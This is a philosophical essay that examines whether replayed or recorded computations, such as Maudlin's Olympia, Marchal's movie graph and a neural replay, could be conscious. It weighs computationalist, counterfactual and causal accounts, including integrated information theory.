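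This reply restricts the sufficiency claim, which Maudlin stated for any machine with the right program. Klein has a good reason for the restriction but concedes something to Maudlin by making it. Olympia behaves as Klara's table of rules specifies in every possible case. If only Klara is conscious, then the table does not determine whether a machine is conscious, and consciousness also depends on how the machine gets from one state to the next.

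### How many alternatives a machine needs

Maudlin assumes that a machine is running a program only if it would respond correctly to every input. Klein (2008) rejects this assumption in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*. The problem is that consciousness seems to depend on what a system is doing, while computation seems to depend on how the whole system is built, including parts that are doing nothing. Klein ties the activity of computing entirely to changes in the material that carries it out and to that material's dispositions, which are tendencies to behave in certain ways in certain circumstances, as salt tends to dissolve in water. On this account, a system can run a program on some inputs without being able to run it on all of them.

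A pocket calculator whose division circuit has burnt out can still add 17 to 25, even though it would now get divisions wrong. Similarly, a brain with one broken synapse can go on doing anything it was doing that didn't use that synapse, so its owner need not lose consciousness.

It is hard to decide how far this can go. If a machine can run a program on only half of the possible inputs, perhaps it can run it on a tenth, or on just one. A recording deals correctly with exactly one input, so every replay would then count as running the program. Klein can answer that the arm still fails, because no part of it tends to move one way if a trough is full and another way if it is empty, as Klara's gears do. But then the arm is excluded because its movements do not depend on the water, much as Barnes said, and not because of the number of inputs it can handle.

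Hardcastle's *Conscious Computations* draws a related distinction between an algorithm, which covers every case that could arise, and an actual computation, which is one change from an input to an output. She thinks Maudlin confuses the two. If experience depends on the actual computation, it may not matter what a stopped Klara would have done. But the distinction doesn't by itself separate Klara's run from the arm's, so Hardcastle too needs an account of how the actual changes have to come about.

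### Unused dispositions as physical facts

A computationalist may also accept Maudlin's whole description of Olympia but reject the supervenience claim. In *Re: Implementation*, a message in an online discussion with Bruno Marchal, Maloney (1999) wrote that computation depends on the entire physical structure, including parts that are inactive on a particular run, because those parts change the counterfactuals and therefore the program. Marchal asked how an inactive part could be needed for an experience during a single run.

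A disposition has a physical basis even if it is never triggered. A wine glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because of how its molecules hold together. Likewise, a rusty chain differs physically from a sound one before anybody pulls it. On this view, experience still depends entirely on physical facts, but these include how a system is built as well as what is happening in it. Two runs of Olympia with different chains are then physically different, so any difference in experience between them would come with a physical difference.

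Maudlin anticipated this reply. He thinks a toothache is complete while it is happening, so only what is going on then should matter. He adds that widening the supervenience claim does not explain how a piece of metal that touches nothing could end a pain. The first point may assume what he needs to prove, since a computationalist can say that some events depend on standing conditions. A chess move happens at a particular moment, but it counts as a chess move only because of the rules, most of which don't apply to that move. The second point is harder to answer. We can explain why rules make moving a piece of wood count as a chess move, but nobody has explained how an unused chain could contribute to what a toothache feels like.

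The rusting chains are a particular problem for a strict version of the view. Each chain deals with an unexpected value at only one trough, so if a machine must get every case right, the failure of a single chain out of 300,000 would end the whole toothache. Someone who accepts Klein's point about partial implementation can avoid such a sudden end. But if all the chains rust through one by one, the toothache still has to stop at some stage, even though the arm moves the same way throughout.

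### Removing the alternatives from a machine that works

What Olympia would have done in other circumstances depends on a vast amount of added machinery, so the construction can seem like a trick. Other arguments start with an ordinary working system and remove its ability to do anything other than what it actually does.

*Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) begins with a robot, R1, whose program supposedly gives it the experience of seeing a red square. The square stays in front of its camera throughout. At each point where the program could branch, Bishop deletes the branch it did not take. After enough deletions, the program can follow only one path. This robot, R2, goes through the same states as R1 but could not respond to any other input.

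If alternatives matter, the robot's experience of red must change or disappear somewhere between R1 and R2. But each deletion removes only instructions the robot was never going to carry out. Bishop finds it implausible that such instructions could affect the experience, so he concludes that R1 and R2 either have the same experience or both have none. He then uses Putnam's labels to match R2's single sequence of states to a simple counter or a rock. So if R1 has experience, rocks do too, which Bishop takes as a reason to reject the idea that running a program produces experience.

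This argument resembles Chalmers's thought experiment in which chips gradually replace neurons. Bishop reports Chalmers's objection that the chips keep all the sensitivity of the neurons, while R2 has become a clockwork toy. Bishop replies by supposing that a camera fault leaves R1's image memory permanently holding a picture of a red square. R1 no longer responds to what is in front of it, but its program runs as usual on the same data, so its experience should be unchanged.

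The example of the damaged camera does not show as much as Bishop needs. R1 can no longer respond to the world, but its program could still respond to a different image if one got into its memory. R1 is like a blind person whose visual cortex still works. R2's program has also lost the ability to respond to a different image.

The deletions are more persuasive, because it is hard to see how an unused instruction could brighten or dim a colour. But the last step, from R2 to the rock, does not follow. R2 may still add numbers and pass the results from one part to another, while no part of the rock corresponds to those numbers or to R2's parts. Someone could therefore accept that R2 sees red and deny that the rock does. Bishop gets from R2 to the rock by treating each state as if it had no parts, which Chalmers's definition rules out.

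Ron Chrisley also replied to Bishop, in the talk *Counterfactual computational vehicles of consciousness* (2006). He argued that Putnam's and Searle's arguments work only against a notion of computation that leaves out causes or gives them too small a role. He considers a strongly causal notion much more plausible, and with it one can look for a physical difference between a system that could have done something else and one that has lost that ability.

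*Counterfactuals, Computation, and Consciousness* (Muhlestein, 2013) describes a case in which the working system is complete. A computer emulates the brain of a man called Woody in whatever detail is necessary. It takes its random numbers from a fixed table, so the emulation does the same thing whenever it starts from the same state with the same input. When the experimenters ask Woody whether he is conscious and supply signals for the smell of roses, he says that he is and that he smells a lovely rose.

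Muhlestein then moves Woody to a huge grid of identical cells. Each cell has a lamp, detectors for light from its eight neighbours, and a small circuit that uses their readings to turn the lamp on or off. The cells follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life, which can carry out any computation an ordinary computer can. The experimenters film the lamps during the conversation about the rose, reset the grid, and run it again with the film projected onto it. Marchal's earlier argument about a filmed network was an important inspiration for this arrangement.

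The film matches the lamps exactly, so every cell does what it would have done without it. But some of the projector's light scatters into the detectors of neighbouring cells, so wherever the film shows a lamp on, the neighbours receive an "on" signal whether or not the lamp is lit. If Woody received a different input, the film's old pattern would disrupt the new one, and the grid would soon stop computing anything sensible.

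If consciousness requires being able to respond differently to different input, Woody's should vanish when the projector comes on. Muhlestein makes this look stranger by adding a device that compares the input with the original and switches off the projector if they differ. The system as a whole can now respond correctly again, so Woody's consciousness should return, although the device does nothing during the run. The experimenters could even replace the device with a promise to turn off the projector before changing the input, and then how conscious Woody is would depend on how reliably they keep their promises.

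Muhlestein, responding to proposals like Chrisley's, agrees that the grid with the projector differs physically from the grid without it. But a grid with brighter lamps also differs physically from one with dimmer lamps, and no computationalist thinks that this affects experience. He asks for a difference that changes how the computation works, and finds none in the cells.

The blog Conscious Entities reports Muhlestein's conclusion that there is no satisfactory way out, and that computation is therefore not sufficient for consciousness. The blog's author once favoured a different answer, that the states of the system must cause one another in the right way and the projector is irrelevant unless it changes that. This answer drops any requirement about what the machine would have done in other circumstances. It still does not make a bare recording conscious, because the pictures in a recording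 do not cause one another.

Whether Woody's cells still affect one another while the projector is on depends on what counts as a cause. A lit lamp and the projected light are each enough to trigger the neighbouring detectors, much as two stones that hit a window together may each be enough to break it. If something is a cause only when the effect would not have happened without it, then the lamp is not a cause, and neither stone is. But most people would say that both stones helped to break the window. In that more ordinary sense, Woody's cells are still affecting one another, and he can go on smelling the rose.

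The blog's author later became less sure of this answer. He had thought that events in a brain cause one another directly, whereas events in a simulation are connected through a model or a script. But ordinary computers also work through stored instructions, so requiring direct causation might rule out the original Woody too.

The 2025 simulation by Gidon and colleagues raises the same problem with five model neurons, because the replay under green light left their activity unchanged but made it impossible for them to do anything else. The researchers conclude that neurons can do the same thing without performing the same computation, and they regard this as a challenge to the view that consciousness arises from computation. This version does not require imagining a solar system of clockwork. Five simulated neurons presumably feel nothing, but that does not matter here because the problem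 concerns what counts as the same computation.

The clamps measure each neuron's voltage all the time, so they are not as idle as Olympia's stopped Klaras. A computationalist who counts unused dispositions can therefore point out that every cell has a working device that would cancel any departure from the record. Barnes's condition, unlike the strict counterfactual one, implies that the original computation is still going on, because the green light is actively causing the first neurons to fire and these are causing others to fire.

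## From a playing record to a motionless film

The projector in Muhlestein's story about Woody comes from an older argument, which Bruno Marchal published in French in 1988, a year before Maudlin's paper. Marchal called it the filmed graph argument, and in English it became the movie graph argument. A graph here is a network of points joined by links. The argument starts with a working artificial brain that works by light, so its neural recording is literally a film, and ends with that film lying still.

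### Six steps

Standish describes the brain as a network of simple elements in a glass plate, which send light to each other the way neurons send pulses. In the English version that Marchal (2008) posted to the Everything List, the brain belongs to a woman called Alice, and its elements are NOR gates. A NOR gate is on only when all its inputs are off, and any computer can be built from enough of them. The plate is flat, so a camera can see every gate. Alice is dreaming, so her brain needs no signals from outside.

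1. The network runs a program that gives Alice a dream, and a camera films every gate. The premise is computationalism.
2. On another run some gates fail, but by an incredible coincidence cosmic rays trigger the gates that were waiting for their signals, each at the right moment. All the activity that matters still occurs, so by physical supervenience Alice still dreams.
3. The film replaces the luck. Someone projects it onto the plate, at the right size and in time with the run, and it supplies every missing signal. The premise is the same, and it still applies when every link is broken.
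4. The plate now has no effect on anything, so someone takes it away. The premise is that removing a part that does no work makes no difference.
5. Without a plate to light up, the lamp does no work either, so someone turns it off. The film keeps running through the dark projector.
6. The film stops, and an observer moves past it instead. The premise is that motion is relative, so this is equivalent to the film moving past the observer.

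If all six steps are sound, whether Alice dreams depends on whether somebody is moving past a strip of film. Bruno Marchal concludes that computationalism and physical supervenience can't both be true. In a message of 8 May 2015, he says that Maudlin's argument shows the same conflict, but that Maudlin leans towards giving up computationalism, while Marchal himself leans towards giving up materialism.

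The cosmic rays come from an earlier message, in which Marchal (2008) has Alice take an exam with a failing brain and asks whether she was a zombie while she wrote her answers. Standish replied that the argument should work if the gates that control her output are intact and the rays trigger them correctly. In *MGA 3* (2008), Marchal defends this step with a principle he credits to Daniel Dennett, that neurons have no intelligence and still less foresight. A gate responds to the light that reaches it, whether from another gate, a cosmic ray or a projector.

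That is true of each gate, but Zuboff's scientists used the same reasoning about the halves of a brain, and it doesn't show that the whole network still has an experience. The physical activity also changes slightly, because light no longer crosses the broken links and the projector's beam is new. Standish calls the two processes identical "at the state level", meaning each element is on or off at the same times as before. Someone who thinks experience also depends on the light passing between the gates can stop at the third step without giving up physical supervenience. Muhlestein's version avoids this objection because Woody's cells keep all their connections.

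### Holes in the screen

In the fourth step, Marchal relies on the principle that if a system does what it is supposed to do over some range of activity, both before and after a change, then the change makes no difference for that range. One of his examples is a man who buys a computer with 1,000 processors, finds that he only ever uses 990, and removes the other ten. Likewise, Alice could lose a few neurons that she was not going to use in her exam without any change to her experience.

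Marchal then applies the principle to a film playing on a screen. If somebody cuts a small hole in the screen, that patch interacts with its surroundings just as before, so the hole makes no difference. The hole can grow until there is no screen. He says the same of the film itself. A hole in the film leaves a gap in the picture, but the rest of the picture never depended on the missing patch, so this hole can also grow, until the projector is running with no film. He then asks whether Alice's dream could depend on the projection of an empty film.

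The principle is plausible for ten spare processors, because the other 990 keep doing the work. In a film, no part does any work for another part, so every part passes the test. If a choir's singers stand in separate soundproof booths, any one of them can leave without affecting the others, but the singing stops if they all leave.

A believer in physical supervenience can say the same about Alice. If her dream depended on the gates going on and off, it ended when someone took the plate away and that activity stopped. The absurdity of a dream with an empty film is therefore at least as much a problem for Marchal's principle as for physical supervenience.

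### Pictures beside a railway

Marchal's second argument doesn't involve holes. On one imaginary planet, people watch films as big as a cinema screen, which pass behind a flashing light. On another, only train passengers watch films. The frames stand beside the railway line, each with its own lamp, and the train goes fast enough for passengers to see 24 frames a second. If the frames were a metre apart, the actor's five-minute film would take up 7.2 kilometres of track, and the train would travel at 86 kilometres an hour. A film of her neurons with one frame per millisecond would need 300 kilometres of track and a train travelling at 3,600 kilometres an hour.

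Nobody has to watch a film for it to play, so the train can be empty. An empty train contributes nothing, so it doesn't have to run, and then the lamps aren't needed either. Alice's dream would then have to depend on a row of still pictures, which Marchal describes as "completely inert in time and space".

Standish reports a version in which the film lies on a very large table. Anyone who runs along the table sees the frames in their original order, as if a projector were showing them. It seems absurd that Alice would dream while someone runs and stop dreaming when the runner gets tired.

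But the relativity of motion does not establish this much. It only makes a still film with a moving viewer equivalent to a moving film with a still viewer. A film in a projector also moves relative to the lamp, which changes the light on the screen from moment to moment. When the film lies on the table, only the runner's view changes. Someone who accepted that Alice dreams during the projection could therefore reasonably say that her dream ended when the lamp went off.

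Another member of the list, Günther, doubted that the motionless film was needed. He thought that if materialism requires sufficiently complex causes and effects to connect the physical states, the projected film already creates the conflict. If materialism does not require them, he found the motionless film unconvincing. However, a materialist who requires these connections could agree with the computationalist that nobody dreams during the projection, so there would be no conflict.

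Abram Demski pointed out in reply to Marchal that the railway also raises a problem about time. The frames are all there at once, so Alice's mental moments no longer come before and after one another in the normal way. They are only related in some way that she would experience as time, and Demski could not find a satisfactory account of that relation. If she remembers an earlier moment, it is because of her current brain state, which would be the same if the earlier frames were removed.

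Brent Meeker, who also took part in both discussions, thought the trouble began with dividing a process into frozen moments and assuming that they keep everything time requires. Memories and other brain processes are spread out and run in parallel, and nerve signals are far slower than light. This is a good reason to doubt that one frame could hold a whole experience. Seeing a flash takes roughly a tenth of a second, or about a hundred frames of the actor's neural recording. If no single frame contains the seeing, it is not obvious that a series of frames does when nothing leads from one to the next.

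Bruce Kellett took the opposite view in LizR's thread. He thought the speed of playback was irrelevant, so even static states would be enough. He cited the physicist Julian Barbour's book *The End of Time*. As Kellett remembered it, the book describes each state of the world as complete and containing records that give the illusion of time passing. He also mentioned the block universe, the view that past, present and future all exist equally. If that is right, he said, we are only conscious recordings ourselves.

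This position is consistent, but it has far-reaching implications. If each state is complete, the order of the frames doesn't matter, and one frame would keep its moment of experience if somebody burned the rest. Kellett himself said that the states need no connection with one another. The comparison with the block universe is also imperfect. The laws of physics connect the states of a block universe, so the actor's brain at one moment helps explain her brain at the next, whereas the frames beside the railway are in the right order only because somebody put them there.

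### Whether a dreaming film is absurd

On 26 March 2015 Marchal wrote that physical supervenience leads to the absurd conclusion that experience depends on a static film. Kellett called this an invalid "argument from incredulity", because the conclusion seeming absurd to Marchal is not evidence that it is false. A member who signed as PGC answered that Marchal was using a standard form of proof, assuming a claim and deriving a contradiction from it. Kellett asked where the contradiction was, and LizR, who had read Marchal's papers, also wanted to know.

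The contradiction comes from combining Maudlin's claims of supervenience, sufficiency and necessity with the claim that the projected film reproduces the activity of Alice's brain but performs no nontrivial computation. Sufficiency implies that Alice dreams in the original run. Supervenience implies that she has the same dream during the projection, but necessity rules this out. Kellett can avoid the contradiction by denying that experience requires a nontrivial computation. He can then say that Alice dreams in the original run because the plate is running the right program, and again during the projection because the same activity occurs. This position is consistent, though many people would find a dreaming film hard to believe.

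Kellett said that physical supervenience and computationalism were incompatible, but that nobody had proved which was false. PGC agreed that the argument proves only the incompatibility. Even that depends on counting the necessity claim as part of computationalism, as Marchal does. Standish's complaint that the argument works only if conscious recordings are absurd is about the same gap. People who accept the necessity claim can stop at the projection, but everyone else needs another reason to reject a dreaming film, which the motionless film is supposed to provide.

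Marchal's main answer is that a film contains no computation and only records that one took place. He compares it to a Gödel number, which encodes a statement or calculation according to fixed rules. Someone who knows the rules can recover the calculation from the number, but the number does not calculate anything. Meeker had written that a program's run, written out on paper, is as much a calculation as transistors switching. Marchal disagreed because the written version is only a description. *Objections et raffinements*, part of his French thesis (Marchal, 1999), includes the heading "Et si le film rêvait?" ("What if the film were dreaming?").

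This account explains well how a computation differs from a record of one. Long division written on a sheet of paper doesn't change, and a person has to do the dividing. But the account supports only the claim that the film performs no computation. Kellett can accept that claim, and the account gives him no reason to think that experience requires computation.

Marchal's explanation of what the film lacks also changed. In 2008 he warned against arguing that the film cannot be conscious because it would not respond correctly to other inputs. Maudlin's method could defeat that argument by attaching idle machinery that would respond, as it does for Olympia, so Marchal used the holes and the railway instead. But in 2015 he wrote that a computation differs from a film because it is right about the cases that don't arise. He can hold both views because he thinks these alternatives belong to the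 mathematical computation and not to any machine, so adding idle parts to a projector would not help. Someone who thinks experience depends on physical things has no reason to accept that the alternatives belong only to the mathematics.

### What Marchal puts in place of matter

Marchal keeps computationalism and gives up physical supervenience. He attaches Alice's experience to the computation itself, which he believes exists in arithmetic whether or not anybody runs it, just as the number 13 exists whether or not anybody counts to it. On this view, a brain only makes it more likely that her consciousness will show itself to us, and neither the plate nor playing the film brings her dream into being.

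Marchal says the film is still worth keeping, because someone might use it to rebuild Alice if her brain broke down completely. He adds that showing the film slightly reduces the chance of rebuilding her, since projectors scratch film. A detailed film of the plate could be more useful for this than the actor's neural recording, because the film might show how the gates are connected as well as when they flash.

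In a May 2015 message that Bruno Marchal quoted the next day, Kellett objected that the argument never gets rid of matter. When a film takes over the work of Alice's broken gates, one physical device replaces another, as when Marchal's doctor replaces a brain with a computer. The film and the projector are as physical as the plate, and Kellett thought no experience would remain if someone removed them too.

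This is a strong objection to the idea that experience doesn't need matter. It is less effective against the claim that computationalism and physical supervenience conflict, because that conflict arises while the projector is still running. Marchal also thinks that the projection never contained a dream, and that physical supervenience wrongly implies it did. He could therefore reply that his reason for removing the film is not that the dream can occur without it.

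His own view has a different problem. To describe the computations in arithmetic, he uses the universal dovetailer, a program that runs every possible program a little at a time. It alternates between starting new programs and continuing old ones, so no program has to finish before another can run. If computationalism is true, some of these programs give rise to the actor's experience up to this moment, and they continue in every possible way. Kellett pointed out that in some of them he becomes lighter than air and floats around the room, and asked why we never experience such things.

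Stathis Papaioannou, another member of the group, replied that writing miracles into a universe would take a vast amount of code, whereas an orderly universe needs only a few laws and a starting point. Kellett answered that a few random numbers in the right places would be enough. Marchal agreed that explaining the order of our experience is a real problem for his view. He has proposed a mathematical approach, but called it only the beginning of a solution and said it might fail. Anyone who gives up computationalism instead, as Maudlin does, doesn't have this problem.

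### If the alternatives happen elsewhere

Standish considers another way to avoid the conflict, using the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. On this interpretation, all the possible outcomes of a quantum event occur, each in a different branch of reality, so the alternatives that matter to a computationalist would be real. In some branches, a stray disturbance switches one of Alice's gates on at the wrong time. If her links are working, the other gates respond as the program requires, but a film continues unchanged. The working plate and the film therefore differ in what actually happens across all the branches. Standish uses this to argue that Olympia's spare machines are not idle, since each of them runs in some branch.

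Meeker similarly suggested in LizR's thread that the alternative states are really present in a quantum world. LizR answered that Marchal's argument assumes an ordinary digital computer, so quantum mechanics should be irrelevant to it. Standish would reply that any physical computer is subject to error and noise, so even a program with fixed inputs or none has branches in which something happens differently.

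Standish thinks materialism fails even if there are many worlds. Marchal devised the film argument for a universe too small to run the universal dovetailer for long. If there are many worlds, Standish argues, every possible human experience occurs in some branch anyway. What we observe then depends on how common each experience is among all the computations, and the hardware that runs them doesn't help explain it. He concludes that computationalism is compatible with physical supervenience only if there are many worlds, and that in that case physics must follow from mathematics.

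That argument requires the branches to contain every computation that could produce a human experience. Telmo Menezes doubted this in a comment on *Movie Graph Argument Revisted*, the web page for Standish's draft. Standish replied that every solution to Schrödinger's equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, is realised somewhere. But the usual version of many worlds has only one solution, which contains many branches, and it is uncertain whether those branches contain every possible experience.

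Even if Standish is right about the branches, his proposal has the odd consequence that Alice's dream would depend partly on events in other branches, which can't affect her once the branches have separated. In Maudlin's example, the piece of metal that was supposed to end the machine's toothache was at least inside the machine.

### A world to be conscious of

In 2008, when Marchal asked whether experience could arise from the projected film, Meeker answered "I think yes", though he had some doubt about the word "arise". By 2015 he was arguing that the film is not conscious in our world because it doesn't interact with it. Consciousness has to be consciousness of something, he wrote, and thoughts have meaning only through an external world and what the thinker might do in it. He suggested that we imagine the film is conscious because we can see how it is connected to a brain that was part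 of the world.

Marchal agreed that consciousness must be of something, but his method allows for this by including the surroundings in the simulation. Meeker replied that the result is then much less surprising. A simulated world could contain people who were conscious of that world, and it might look inert to us but full of events to them. He gave the example of *Moby-Dick* simulated on a computer, with Ahab and Ishmael experiencing the hunt for the whale. This does not show that matter is irrelevant, because their world would contain active matter.

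Quentin Anciaux defended Marchal on this point, arguing that a conscious program knows its surroundings only through its inputs. If somebody runs the program again with a recording of those inputs, it receives exactly what it received before, so either both runs are conscious or neither is. Meeker answered that the inputs aren't enough to determine what a thought is about. The same equations can describe two different physical systems, and the same sequence of states might belong to two different thoughts. He believed the context needed to settle this was very broad and included evolutionary history.

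Anciaux's argument applies to a program that really runs a second time, with its own rules producing each state. A film has no inputs in this sense, so it does not follow that a film is conscious if the program is. Meeker's argument may explain why a pattern of firing is about a cup and not something else, but a throbbing headache does not seem to need to be about anything outside the body. Meeker allowed that the conscious part of a program could run without its context, and said that the context gives it meaning. This suggests that isolation could change what Alice's experience is about without ending the experience.

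Standish mentions a related possibility, that a conscious computation needs input from an environment that isn't itself a computation. Marchal chose a dream to avoid this requirement, but Standish points out that a sleeping brain still has input, because it processes random signals that arise in its own synapses. If such noise is essential to dreaming, a network that runs a fixed program with no input could not dream, and the argument would fail at the first step. Nobody has shown that the noise is essential, though, and a fixed list of random numbers, like the one in Woody's computer, would seem to serve the same purpose.

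### Whether a replay adds an experience

Suppose Kellett is right and the actor's boredom occurs during the replay. There may then have been two episodes of boredom, or still only one.

On 25 March 2015, Anciaux and Standish disagreed in LizR's thread about whether rerunning a program produces a new experience. Anciaux had said that a second run must be as conscious as the first. Standish suggested that there might be precisely one sequence of conscious moments, no matter how many times somebody reruns the program or replays a recording. Anciaux answered that physical supervenience would then be false, because if physical activity produces experience, each run produces its own, just as a computer program is in operation every time somebody runs it. Meeker saw no problem, since two physical processes could produce the same conscious thoughts.

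They were partly using "the same" in different senses. A library with three copies of *Middlemarch* has one novel but three physical books. If the actor's boredom is like the novel, playing the recording again adds no new boredom. If it is like a physical book, each playing produces another instance of boredom. Everyone in the exchange agreed that the content would be the same each time.

In ordinary talk, we treat experiences like the books. A headache starts and ends at particular times, and if an exactly similar one comes next week, the sufferer has had two. Maudlin's version of physical supervenience also concerns the experience a system supports over a particular period. It would be false if a brain's activity supported boredom on Monday and the same activity supported nothing on Tuesday. So Anciaux is right about the principle as Maudlin states it.

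In a fuller defence, Standish argues that the film comes from the original process and would have been different if Alice's experience had been different, whereas her experience would have been the same without a film. He concludes that her experience depends only on the original computation, and that replaying the film doesn't attach it to the new time and place. But the film's origin shows only that it carries information about an earlier experience. A photograph of a fire depends on the fire in the same way, and somebody could still use it to arrange a second fire exactly like the first.

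Papaioannou gave a different reason for counting only one conscious moment. If two computers are running his mind, he cannot tell which one he is on, and it makes no difference to him if one of them stops, so there is effectively one moment until both stop. Anciaux replied that there are as many moments as there are computers running, even if the computers are exactly alike. Being unable to tell from the inside does not settle the question. If two people in separate rooms had exactly similar headaches and thoughts, neither could tell which room he was in, but there would still be two headaches.

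Marchal thought both sides were right in a sense. If 100 computers run his mind, he said, there is one consciousness. But if some of the runs are about to turn hellish, he would rather it were 1 per cent of them than 99 per cent. Meeker asked how this could work. If one run turns hellish and the other 99 continue exactly alike, there are only two different streams of experience. Counting streams gives a 1 in 2 chance of hell, while counting runs gives 1 in 100. Marchal's preference makes sense only if the number of runs matters.

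Standish faces the same difficulty. He holds that we should expect to have the experiences that are most common among the dovetailer's computations, so he gives repeated computations some weight when he works out what a person is likely to experience. But he also says that repeating a computation adds no new experience. These claims may be consistent, but the weight then needs an explanation that doesn't involve the number of people having the experience.

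In *Quantity of Experience*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2006) argues that two brains in identical states have two exactly similar experiences rather than one. One of his reasons is ethical. The universe may be so large that every possible human experience occurs somewhere in it, if only by chance. If identical experiences counted as one, causing someone pain would add no pain to such a universe, because that experience would already exist elsewhere. It is very hard to believe that the size of the universe could make cruelty harmless.

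Bostrom also considers cases between one brain and two. In one case, a computer's wires and switches are all twice as wide as they need to be. An engineer gradually slides a sheet of insulation down the middle of each while the program runs, until there are two computers doing the same thing. If there was one experience at the start and two at the end, the number has to change in between. Bostrom suggests that the number of identical experiences need not be whole, so there could be one and a half. This adds an option to Chalmers's thought experiment about replacing neurons with chips. During the replacement, the amount of experience could fall while its quality stayed the same, so Joe would still see bright red and not tepid pink.

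Bostrom's argument is about brains and computers that are working normally. It shows only that if a replay has experience, we should count that experience separately. Whether replays have experience matters for researchers who might one day replay an animal's agony. If Standish is right, they did the harm when they made the recording, and a thousand replays would add none. If replays do produce experience and Bostrom is right about how to count it, the animal would suffer a thousand more times.

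## Whether the parts must act on one another

While the actor played her scene, her neurons made one another fire, but in a replay the record makes each of them fire. Many people would deny that a replay has experience for this reason. This objection differs from the complaint that a replay could not have gone differently, though the two sound similar. A system whose parts act on one another may still be unable to go differently, and a system that could have gone differently may have parts that don't act on one another.

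### Two neurons and a record

For neurons *a* and *b* in the experiment of Gidon and colleagues, the difference looks like this, where an arrow means "makes fire":

- Original experience: *a* → *b*
- Replay: record → *a*, and record → *b*

A list of firing times doesn't record which firings caused which, so it would be the same in both cases. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) uses dominoes to make a similar point. Two identical rows start to topple together. The fall of the third domino in one row reliably predicts the fall of the fourth in both rows, but the third domino knocks over only the fourth in its own row. During the replay, *a*'s firing likewise still predicts *b*'s without causing it.

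To separate the requirement that parts act on one another from a requirement about what they would do in other circumstances, suppose an experimenter can connect two neurons, *a* and *b*, in four ways. In a normal connection, *a* excites *b*. With a backup, *a* still excites *b*, but an electrode will fire *b* if *a*'s pulse fails to arrive. With a monitor, a drug blocks the synapse and the electrode fires *b* from the record, but a sensor switches the electrode off if *a* doesn't fire at the recorded time. In a plain replay, the electrode fires *b* whatever *a* does.

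| Connection | Does *a* make *b* fire? | Would *b* have stayed silent if *a* had? |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Yes | Yes |
| Backup | Yes | No |
| Monitor | No | Yes |
| Plain replay | No | No |

The backup electrode never does anything, so *a* acts on *b* as it would in a normal brain, although *b* would have fired even if *a* had not. With the monitor, *b* would have responded correctly to a silent *a*, as Maudlin's Olympia would have, but *a* contributes only by not tripping the sensor.

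Like Barnes's condition, a requirement of actual causation therefore avoids part of Maudlin's argument, because an electrode that never fires can't take an experience away. But the requirement lacks an explanation of why how green looks should depend on one neuron making another fire, when the same firing would have happened anyway.

### Integrated information theory

Supporters of integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, start from features they think every experience has, such as being a single whole. They infer that an experience is identical to a structure of causes and effects within a physical system. They use φ (phi) for how much the system acts on itself as a whole, and they hold that a system with φ = 0 has no experience.

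Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, define causes and effects by intervention. An experimenter sets the parts to each possible state and sees what follows. Take two neurons that copy each other, so that each is on if the other was on a moment before, and suppose both are on. The effect of *a* on *b* is then

p(*b* on | *a* on) × log₂ [p(*b* on | *a* on) ÷ p(*b* on)]

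where p(*b* on) is the average chance that *b* comes on when the experimenter sets *a* on half the time and off the other half.

| | Chance of *b* if *a* is on | Chance of *b* if *a* is off | Average | Effect of *a* on *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *b* is free | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | log₂ 2 = 1 |
| A clamp holds *b* on | 1 | 1 | 1 | log₂ 1 = 0 |

The clamp turns *b* on regardless of what *a* does, so *a* has no effect on it. If *a* is clamped too, separating the neurons loses nothing, and φ is zero. Adding more clamped neurons leaves φ at zero. This is why Gidon and colleagues conclude that, on this theory, the participant loses consciousness as soon as the replay begins, before anyone blocks a synapse.

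They rightly group the theory with those that require cause and effect between neurons, but its calculation doesn't depend on what actually fired *b*. The backup electrode also makes *b*'s chance of firing 1 whether or not *a* fires, so *a*'s effect is zero even when *a* is what fired *b*. The theory requires neurons to be able to make a difference to one another, so it agrees with the view that alternatives matter about the four connections.

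Albantakis and colleagues accept the consequences. They calculate Φ, the total amount of causal structure, for a network of five simple units and get 10.8. If one unit falls silent but still works, Φ rises slightly. If somebody fixes that unit in its silent state, Φ drops to 3.3, because the unit can no longer be in any other state. The activity at that moment is the same in both silent cases, so a neural recording would not distinguish them, yet the theory implies different experiences. They think a working brain that was completely inactive could have an experience, such as a feeling of "pure presence", but not if it were fixed in that inactive state.

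Integrated information theory implies that the participant sees nothing even in a replay under the original green light, when the clamps are almost idle, because of what the clamps would have done in other circumstances. This contradicts physical supervenience as Maudlin states it, and his example of the hanging piece of metal is a fair test of whether one can believe the theory's implication.

According to the theory, most simulations would not be conscious either. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) analysed pairs of small systems, one of them a basic computer that simulates the other perfectly. In an example from *Only what exists can cause*, a computer with 117 logic gates simulates a system with four. The four gates form a single whole with φ above zero, but the computer as a whole has φ = 0. Some of its parts,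 such as the clock and the memory registers, have a little causal structure of their own, but this would be the same whatever the computer was simulating. Findlay and colleagues conclude that a digital computer might simulate the neurons in a human brain without reproducing the person's experience.

According to the theory, neither simulation nor replay on an ordinary computer would bring back the actor's experience. The reason is the computer's physical layout, not its material. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) allows that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural one would be conscious. On that hardware, the theory would separate simulation from replay. If somebody ran such a brain freely and then forced its elements through a recording of the run, only the free run would have the experience.

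### Theories about what the brain does

According to global workspace theory, many specialised systems in the brain work unconsciously, and information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to all of them. Gidon and colleagues think the theory does not necessarily conflict with the replay being conscious, because the replay would reproduce the same pattern of broadcasting. They suspect that the theory's supporters might be more sceptical once the synapses stop working, but they find nothing in the theory to justify the added scepticism.

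There is some reason, though, to think the parts must act on one another. Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) describe broadcasting in *The Unfolding Argument* as making information available for other areas to use. During a replay, signals about the green light may still reach the areas for memory and speech, but those areas can't use them, since the record fixes everything they do. If the pattern were enough by itself, a screen with a light for each neuron would be broadcasting too, which a workspace theorist would probably not accept.

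The theory is not precise enough to settle whether the parts must act on one another. Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, notes that one can read it as describing a function that even a giant lookup table could perform, or as requiring a particular kind of mechanism. Nobody has said which behaviour would show that a lookup table contains a workspace. A more cautious reading is that a broadcasting network is sufficient for consciousness in healthy adults, which implies nothing about replays or computers.

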